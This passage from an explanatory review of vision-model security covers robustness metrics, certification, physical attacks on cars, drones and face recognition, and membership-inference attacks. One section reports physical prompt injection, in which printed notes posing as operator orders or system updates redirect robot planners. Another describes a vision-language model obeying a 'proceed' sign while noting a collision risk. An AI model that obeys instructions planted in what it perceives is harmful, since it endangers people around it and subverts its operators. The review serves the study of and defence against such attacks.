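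Scionis and colleagues rank models by a Defense Optimality Index, which is the area under a model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary best model. On each image, the imaginary model is as hard to fool as whichever real model in the comparison does best on that image. The choice of measure can change the winner. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, two CIFAR-10 models share the lead among the 20 with 67.8%, ahead of a third with 66.5%. But the third has the highest index, 87.7% against 83.8% for the runner-up.

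Whether that makes it the better model depends on which budgets matter to the user. The index gives equal weight to equal stretches of the curve, including those where the changes are large enough for people to see. Its value also depends on which other models are in the comparison. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack remained stronger than the new attacks by an average of 0.2 points on models that Scionis and colleagues had held back for testing. The new attacks all rely on gradients, so gradient masking can defeat them too. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to anticipate changes across budgets with less computation, using quantities that a brief attack already produces.

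The choice of norm matters even more than the budget. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ index ranks 16th of 20 under ℓ2. Under ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, AutoAttack at its usual budget cuts this model's accuracy to 9.1%. Talluri tested leading models under several kinds of change and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. A model's robustness under its best norm is therefore a poor guide to its security.

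### Robustness with a proof

All the figures so far depend on known attacks, which can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound, because each one is a proof that no change of a given size can alter the model's answer for a particular image.

Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain certificates for large models. It starts with any classifier f and builds a second classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

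R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because changing the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much, whatever f is. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers the winner's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.32 could lower it from 90% to about 74%, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the runner-up may tie.

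Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% for changes with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, at a time when no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet. No future attack can overturn the theorem, but it covers only changes with a small ℓ2 norm. A change of 4/255 in each of an image's 150,528 numbers, which the leaderboard's ImageNet test permits, has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius in the example. The certificate doesn't guarantee that g withstands such a change. It also doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or a rotation of the camera, which can look small to a person but have a very large ℓ2 norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about the method.

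A larger σ would widen the radius if pA stayed the same, but in practice pA falls as σ rises because f has to recognise objects through more noise. A σ of 0.5 is already half the full brightness range. An operator therefore cannot get an arbitrarily large radius by adding noise.

The certificate applies only to g, not to f. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the operator has to estimate pA from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the true pA could be as low as about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, which cuts the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Using more copies narrows this gap but takes longer.

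A certificate does not show that the answer is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this fact to measure the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers, rating an attack as stronger when the certified radius around a misclassified altered image is larger. Software that produces proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a test that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

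### Defects or useful patterns?

One explanation for why such small changes can fool a model is that adversarial examples are defects. On this view, the model has learned quirks that correspond to nothing in the world, because of limited data or an imperfect training method. A better method could then remove these quirks without affecting accuracy on ordinary images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns that do help to predict the class. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let F(x) be a number the model computes from an image x. F is useful if the average of y·F(x) is positive, because F then tends to have the right sign. It is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by changing each image within the budget. Suppose cat photographs had a faint texture that raised certain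 pixels by 2/255, and dog photographs had one that lowered the same pixels by 2/255. People would not see the texture, but a model could classify very well by adding it up over thousands of pixels. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 could turn one texture into the other.

Their best-known experiment tested whether the changes in adversarial examples contain such patterns. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing model assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new model trained on these images did far better than guessing on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Since the visible objects had no relation to the new labels, the new model must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to real cats and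 frogs.

This also helps explain why an adversarial example for one model often fools another. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that different models can find the same patterns because the patterns are reliably present in real images. The patterns are therefore more than noise from one training set, even if people cannot recognise them.

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. Nakkiran made this objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a 2019 reply in the journal *Distill*. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other models and from which a new model could learn nothing useful about real images. So both kinds exist, but it is still unclear how much of a typical model's weakness each explains. The answer matters because a model loses some accuracy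 when it drops a useful pattern, but not when it drops a quirk.

More recent explanations focus on how models represent images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the problem to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with around 10 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, almost any picture of a dog or a ship is close to one of them.

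The account predicts that robust networks have fewer such directions, and Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this across 18 networks. This correlation does not show which causes the other. Adversarial training directly removes wrong answers near the training images, so it may shrink these regions as a by-product of making the network robust.

### Vision-language models

Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images helps CLIP with sketches and some unfamiliar distortions, but it has not made CLIP similarly resistant to attack. Salvatore and colleagues applied their method to a CLIP model that takes 224 × 224 images. Starting from noise, they produced images with cosine similarities of at least 0.6 to texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", whereas a real photograph of a cat typically has a similarity of only about 0.3 to "an image of a cat". The generated images varied in more than 135,000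 of 150,528 possible directions, and the number was almost the same when the text was random letters.

The min-max objective can be adapted to an image encoder such as CLIP's. The inner step searches for the small change to an image that moves its embedding furthest from the original, and the outer step adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the embedding back. A language model that uses the retrained encoder's image embeddings should then gain some protection, though the text side of the system needs its own defences.

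Vision-language models are harder to compare than classifiers because some answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a measure of robustness that needs no attack. They map which pixels most affect a model's output, extract the edges from this map and from the image, and measure how well the two sets of edges match. The idea is that robust models respond to the outlines of objects and fragile ones to scattered pixels. When the researchers shuffled the positions in the map, the measure became much worse at ranking models.

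The measure was tested on 38 models, including classifiers, CLIP-style models and models that answer questions about images. Averaged over eight test conditions, it ranked two models in the same order as an attack-based test 83.72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. It ranked five question-answering models in under two minutes, using ten unlabelled images unrelated to the task. For comparison, AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a single large classifier.

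That makes it a plausible first filter for a long list of models. It still ranks about one in six pairs of models differently from the attacks, and it doesn't measure how often even the best model fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established a general theoretical link between matching edges and robustness, so a developer who trained a model to score well might improve the score more than the robustness.

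## Security of the whole vision system

Suppose an impostor at the passport gate holds up a tablet showing a photograph of the passport's real owner. The match score is high and the gate opens. The model has matched the faces correctly, because the tablet and the passport show the same person, so higher robust accuracy would not prevent the attack. The gate needs a way to tell a live face from a picture, or an officer who can see the tablet.

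Security is a property of a whole system facing an attacker who has a goal, limited resources and usually several ways in. It is broader than adversarial robustness, which is a property of the model alone, for a fixed set of changes to its input. Besides the model, the system includes the camera, any other sensors, the software that tracks objects between video frames, and the people who supervise it. Any of these can be a weak point, but can also stop an attack that fools the model.

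A model that is easily fooled in the laboratory can still be hard to exploit on the road. *SoK* (2022), a review of security research on automated driving, reports that an attack can fool a car's object detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect how the car tracks the object. Yet 74.6% of the papers it covers tested only the component under attack.

### The classes of attack

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which it last revised in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit images and see the answers.

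Evasion attacks change the input to a trained model. They include stickers on road signs and the small pixel changes that AutoAttack searches for.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. Poisoning can lower a model's accuracy in general or cause errors on only a few chosen images. A backdoor is a subtler form. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to a training set and labels them "speed limit". Training lowers the loss on these pictures by linking the square to the wrong class, and it can do so without changing the model's answers on ordinary stop signs. The model then passes an accuracy test on clean images, but anyone who puts a yellow square on a real sign can trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are unusual because they require control of both the training data and the later input. In clean-label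 poisoning, the attacker cannot choose the labels, so a check for wrong labels would not find the tampering.

The trigger for a backdoor can be an everyday object. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a backdoor in lane detection that is triggered by traffic cones. Developers who download a pretrained backbone also risk getting one that somebody has tampered with, and testing their own training data would not reveal the tampering.

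Model theft requires only the ability to submit images to a model. The attacker records the model's outputs for many images and trains a second model to reproduce them. The copy saves the attacker the cost of developing a model and serves as a white-box substitute for designing evasion attacks. NIST calls this model extraction and classifies it as a privacy attack, together with attacks that extract training data.

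Other attacks aim to make a system slow or unavailable. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that flood a car's tracking software with false objects, delaying its response to real ones.

For models that generate text, the taxonomy adds indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. For a vision-language model, this material can be a printed sign in front of the camera. The taxonomy leaves out conventional hacking, such as stealing the gate administrator's password, although an attacker may well find that easier.

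### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the system in one commercially sold car on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They used stickers to try to keep four cars of different brands, all 2023 or 2024 models, from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs.

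Carmakers keep their models secret, so the team designed the stickers to fool two public detection models, using three published attack methods. Some of the cars recognise only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

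Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, both against the stop sign on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against models unknown to the attacker. The original figures were also a poor guide to which method would work. A method with a reported success rate of 89.8% never fooled any of the four cars, while one with 18.9% fooled a car in all three attempts.

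Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single measured rate of zero. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. This estimate seems high, because it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

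They suggest that memory explains part of the gap. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the place where it stood. Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to recognise a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time. A test that averages over the chances gives the attack a score of 90%, but the car misses the sign altogether with a probability of only

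0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Memory makes fake signs more likely to fool the car, although it makes hiding attacks less likely to succeed. If a fake has a 0.1 probability of fooling the car at each of 20 chances, the car registers it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the chances are not independent and the true effect is smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the published figures of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

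Memory cannot fully explain the results, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the one car that the stickers fooled did remember stop signs. The slow driving may also have helped the cars, because it gave them many more chances to recognise the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph.

Simulated driving gives similar results. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested earlier object-hiding attacks on a complete driving system, in which each decision affects what the camera records next. None caused a collision or a traffic violation, even though such attacks can make the detector miss an object more than 70% of the time, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026). Attacks designed for the whole system were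 significantly more effective, so the rest of the system offers less protection against attackers who take it into account. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little research on why some attacks on models don't cause system failures, which makes it hard for a carmaker to know how far to rely on this protection.

### When the rest of the system makes things worse

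Some camera drones follow a person by keeping the box around them the same size in the picture. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this rule with a printed umbrella. The pattern makes the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches as if its target were moving away. In the designs made for this purpose, the box shrinks further as the drone gets closer.

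The team flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within nine metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow at only about two metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these drones. In ground tests on four tracking models whose details the team fully knew, every pattern brought the drone within nine metres every time. The attack therefore transferred imperfectly to commercial drones, much as the traffic-sign attacks did, but the drone's distance control turned an error in bounding-box size into a collision.

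Researchers often propose adding sensors to make vehicles more secure, since a sticker that fools a camera should not fool radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, 16 of which propose this defence, but found no experimental evidence in those 16 that it would stop the attack in question. Only six of the 48 studies test attacks on the step that combines the sensors' data. In a software simulation, Khan and colleagues attacked camera and lidar together and produced convincing phantom objects. Most of the 48 studies also relied on simulation or recorded data, so it is still unclear how much protection extra sensors give on real roads.

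### Signs that a robot obeys

Vision-language models can plan a robot's actions from a camera image and a typed command. Because they can also read text in the image, an attacker can exploit them without making them misperceive anything. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path, where the correct command was to stop. They printed a sign telling the car to proceed and placed it on or beside the obstacle.

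Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in about 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. For the openly available model InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it. These are rates of wrong commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, not collision rates. One of GPT-4o's written explanations included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still followed the sign.

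Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the same weakness in 5,670 trials. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, with a paper note in view, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. They counted an attack as successful if the plan matched what the note's author wanted.

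| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Model follows the note, if it mentions it | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Successful attacks, no defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| With an instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| With a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With all text in the image covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

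The third row is roughly the product of the first two. Qwen3-VL is safer because it mentions the notes less often and follows fewer of those it mentions. Neither a harmless greeting nor notes that looked like ordinary labels ever changed a plan in the attacker's favour. Notes disguised as a system update, an operator's order or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Spelling out the sorting rule in the command made these two models more vulnerable, apparently because the notes could then rewrite that rule.

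The experiment is smaller than its number of trials suggests. Each model received 63 different photographs with three commands, and the ten repeats of each case used a setting that keeps answers nearly constant. The robot arm also never moved. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Covering all text stopped every attack, but it also prevents a robot from reading a medicine label or a car from reading road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test with edited street scenes in which one model turned right because of an advertisement and one drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A safe driving system has to ignore the advertisement and obey the road sign, so it must judge which text has authority over it. Burbano and colleagues add that checking who gave an instruction works only within a known group, such as a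 household, and not on a public street.

### Masks and photographs at the gate

The tablet at the passport gate is a presentation attack, the standard term for showing a face recognition camera something meant to defeat the system's purpose. An impostor wants to pass as somebody else, while a person on a watchlist wants to avoid recognition. Software that detects such attacks runs alongside the software that compares faces, and testers measure it by two error rates:

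- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom it wrongly flags as attackers.

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but rejects more genuine presentations. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation in still images.

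| Type of attack | Attacks accepted when 1% of genuine users are flagged | Genuine users flagged when 1% of attacks are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20.0% |

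NIST named only the attacks that several developers detect well, so the named attacks alone give too favourable a picture. Limiting type 4 attacks to a 1% success rate would mean stopping 2,000 legitimate travellers a day in a hall that handles 10,000. Even the zero rate for silicone masks is somewhat uncertain, because it comes from 207 images and the true rate could be as high as about 1.4% at 95% confidence.

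The best figures also come from different algorithms, but an airport that buys only one has to use it against every type of attack. An informed impostor will choose the type that algorithm detects worst. This can take little effort, since every algorithm did worse on photographs when the edges of the picture were out of view. Combining the scores of four of the better algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, so a combination is a sensible choice where cost allows.

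An accepted mask must still match the passport photograph, so APCER is not the success rate of the whole attack. The test left out special hardware, such as infrared cameras, and systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head, both of which might do better. It also did not cover injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital picture into the software. Ngan and colleagues consider these a particular concern on personal devices, where software cannot easily tell a virtual camera from a real one.

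### Are tiny changes a realistic threat?

The stickers, umbrella, notes and masks in these tests were all visible. This supports the common criticism that research on small perturbation budgets addresses a threat that hardly exists. The criticism depends on several premises that hold in some settings but not in others.

Real attackers often have no need to hide their changes, because people do not find a visible pattern suspicious. When Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, only 5.9% thought the umbrella's pattern looked suspicious. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the concept of an adversarial example beyond changes that people cannot see. But invisibility does help when a person inspects the image, as an official may do with an uploaded passport photograph.

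Critics also argue that attackers cannot control individual pixels. Burbano and colleagues say that small changes often fail under real-world noise, which is plausible for a sign seen through a moving camera. The argument does not apply to injection attacks or to systems that accept uploaded images, because in both cases the attacker controls every pixel value.

Another premise is that attackers do not know the model. The results for cars and drones suggest that not knowing it is a real obstacle, but many developers build on public backbones, whose weights anyone can download, and model theft can give attackers an approximate copy of a private model.

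Attackers usually have an easier option than making tiny changes to an image. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it, and printing a note for a robot to read takes no knowledge of gradients. But human drivers would soon notice a missing sign, whereas a sign that only software misreads might stay up for weeks. Tiny changes are therefore a credible threat to systems that accept files and run on known models, but probably a minor one to a camera on the road.

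Small-norm tests may be worth running as a diagnostic even where the threat is minor. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks assume a great deal about the attacker, but say the main reason to analyse them is to test a system against the worst case and evaluate defences. This reasoning is sound for a system that accepts files, because the attacker can make every change within the test's budget and many others. Accuracy under a real attack can therefore be no higher than robust accuracy. The tests can reveal a weakness, but they cannot show that the system withstands larger changes.

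A model's accuracy against an attacker who can only print signs may be higher than its robust accuracy, because the robust accuracy test includes pixel changes that no printed sign could produce. Robust accuracy is then useful only if models that resist tiny changes also resist stickers and other physical attacks. There is some reason to doubt this, since Talluri cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Defences against misreading also cannot stop an attack that relies on the model reading a note correctly.

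A small-norm score is thus a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it is weak evidence that a product is secure. Records of real attacks would show which threats matter most, but Talluri found no field studies of such attacks among the nine sources in the review.

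## Privacy of the people in the training images

A vision system that works correctly can still reveal information about the people in its training images, many of whom have never used it. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on particular pictures. Although the weights do not store these pictures as files, the adjustments can leave traces that an outsider can detect.

Researchers say a model has memorised a training example when its behaviour depends on that particular example. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained 1,024 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image, they compared its loss in models trained on it with its loss in models not trained on it. The gap was much wider for some images than for others. Some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy, because a model has only a few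 examples of each rare kind of image to learn from.

### Three different leaks

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given image was in its training set. The attacker must already have the image, so the harm comes from what membership implies. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of people with a certain cancer, a patient's membership reveals the diagnosis. The attacker usually submits the image and reads the model's confidence, though some attacks work with less. People can also use the same test to check whether a company trained on their pictures.

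Model inversion reconstructs what a class of training images looks like. If a face recognition model has one class per employee, an attacker can start from noise and adjust the pixels to raise the model's confidence in "employee 412", which may produce a likeness of someone the attacker has never seen. The result combines features that the person's photographs share, and its quality depends partly on how much the model relies on non-robust features. Inversion is easiest with a copy of the weights, which lets the attacker compute gradients, but an attacker without the weights can instead use many queries that return confidence scores. Inversion mainly threatens people who have a class to themselves, since reconstructing a class such as "dog" doesn't reveal what any particular person looks like.

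Verbatim reproduction occurs when a generative model outputs a near-copy of a training image. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, has reproduced some pictures, mostly ones that appeared many times in its training data. An attacker may need only a text prompt, such as the picture's original caption. A copy harms the person shown, if the picture was private, and the photographer or artist who owns it. An attacker who does not have the original must still determine whether an output is a copy or a new image, and Carlini and colleagues point out that membership inference can help.

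Classifiers, like generators, can reveal their training images. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which powerful attackers reconstructed training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership attack accuses every image on which the model has a low loss. It works poorly because a clear photograph of a frog has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, instead estimates how the model would treat the same image in each case:

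1. The attacker collects images like those in the training set and trains many imitations of the target, called shadow models, each on a random half of the collection. With 256 shadow models, each image is in the training sets of 128.
2. For a candidate image, the attacker records the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct class and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This conversion makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
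3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the values from models that did not.
4. The attacker submits the image to the target model, computes φ and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker accuses the image of being a member.

Suppose the target gives an image a probability of about 99.3%, so that φ is 5. For an odd photograph, the curves might centre on 5 if the target was trained on it and on 1 if it was not, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then e⁸, or about 3,000, which is strong evidence of membership. For the clear frog, the centres might be 5.2 and 4.8. The ratio is then 1, so the same 99.3% is no evidence of membership.

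Training shadow models on each new candidate image takes a lot of computation. A version of the attack that needs less uses only shadow models that did not train on the image and checks whether the target model's confidence is surprisingly high for a non-member. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this version found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why average accuracy misleads

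Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members, and the attack flags 100 members and one non-member. It is right about those 100 members and the 9,999 non-members it did not flag, so its accuracy is 10,099 / 20,000, or 50.5%, barely better than guessing. But 100 of the 101 people it flags are members, so the attacker can be almost certain that any flagged person's image was used in training.

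Two other figures describe the attack better. Its true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, is 1%. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags, is 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report the first at a very low value of the second. Their comparison includes a 2019 attack that adjusts the loss for each image's difficulty:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: average accuracy |
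|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Adjusted loss | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The low-loss attack is more accurate on average than the adjusted attack but cannot confidently identify any members. Among the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest losses, only 48% were members. Most of the attack's accuracy comes from recognising non-members by their high losses, which does no harm to anyone.

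Many papers report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages over all thresholds, including those with too many false accusations to be useful.

The 99% in the first example also depends on having equal numbers of members and non-members. If the attacker tested a million candidates and only 10,000 were members, the same rates would lead the attacker to identify 100 members correctly and mistake 99 non-members for members.

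### Attacks on well-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how much LiRA's success depends on overfitting, which makes a model far more confident on its training images than on new ones. With a training recipe like the original one, LiRA identified 10.3% of CIFAR-10 training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the model's accuracy on new images was 93.6%. Altering the training images in more varied ways and limiting the weights more strongly cut LiRA's detection rate to 2.7% and raised accuracy to 94.1%. Adding pretraining on ImageNet cut the detection rate further to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%.

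The ratio of test loss to training loss fell from 71 to 1.9 and then 1.4. A developer can compute this ratio without running an attack, and in these experiments it tracked the risk well. However, the low figure for the pretrained model covers only the CIFAR-10 images and does not measure the risk to people in the pretraining set.

Jebreel and Sánchez also set the threshold without the target model's own training data, which a real attacker would not have. At a much stricter threshold, 91% of the images LiRA flagged as the second model's training data were flagged correctly when training images made up 10% of the candidates. This fell to 67% when they made up 1%. The set of flagged images also changed considerably between training runs, so a flag from a single run is poor evidence that a particular person's image was used in training.

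These results concern attackers who see only the model's outputs. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses the model's weights to build a second image from each candidate image, designed to amplify differences in how the model internally represents members and non-members. This raised the AUC of existing attacks from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore not rely on a good result against LiRA.

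The risk also varies from image to image. In *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reference models to predict which images would reveal most, before sending any to the target model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this selection saved at least 83.1% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on CIFAR-100. An attacker can concentrate on the most exposed images, so a low average risk across all images would falsely reassure the people in them.

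### Differential privacy

No list of failed attacks can rule out a better one. Differential privacy limits every possible attack by limiting how much one record can affect the result of training. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible trained models. Smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ allows for rare exceptions, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

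A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain a woman's photograph and let D′ contain another picture in its place. For any attack, let S be the set of trained models that would lead it to accuse her photograph. P[M(D) ∈ S] is then the chance of a correct accusation, which is the true-positive rate, and P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the chance of a false one. Substituting both into the definition gives

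true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

The definition holds for every S, so the limit also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet. It applies even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows all the other training images.

The strength of this protection depends heavily on ε. With a false-positive rate of 0.01% and δ near zero, an attack can identify at most about 0.03% of members when ε is 1, but about 30% when ε is 8. In the example with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attack that wrongly identifies one non-member as a member could correctly identify at most three members when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

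At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ε = 8 limit on the share of training members an attack can identify exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. LiRA identified only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at that rate in a model with no formal protection. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist attacks well, but the evidence for that has to come mainly from tests.

The limit set by differential privacy also applies to a single record, and a person may have several. A guarantee of ε for one picture weakens to roughly kε for someone with k pictures. CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each. If a face recognition model were trained on 50 photographs of every employee, ε = 1 per photograph would become about 50 per employee, which is too high to limit inversion in practice. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*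 (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) states that differentially private training "provably prevents" membership inference, inversion and extraction. This is fair when ε is small and each person has one picture, but otherwise it needs qualifying.

### How DP-SGD adds the noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out in its standard form. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of images and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first clips each image's gradient g to a maximum length C, multiplying it by C/‖g‖ if it is longer, and then adds random noise to the average. The weights w change by

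w ← w − η · [ (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) · ξ ],

where η is the step size, B the number of images in the batch, σ the noise level and ξ a list of random numbers from the standard bell curve, one per weight.

Suppose the clipping length C is 1, the batch size B is 1,000 and the noise multiplier σ is 2. If an unusual photograph has a gradient of length 5, clipping shortens it to 1, so the photograph can move the average by at most 0.001. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, which is enough to hide the photograph's effect. A pattern shared by 500 of the images can move the average by up to 0.5, so the model still learns it. Clipping has to happen before averaging because otherwise a single extreme image could dominate the batch.

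Each training step reduces privacy. Privacy accounting calculates the total privacy loss from the noise level, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes how better accounting has allowed researchers to prove smaller values of ε for the same algorithm. Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to report their accounting method because a tighter calculation can be mistaken for a better training method.

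### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

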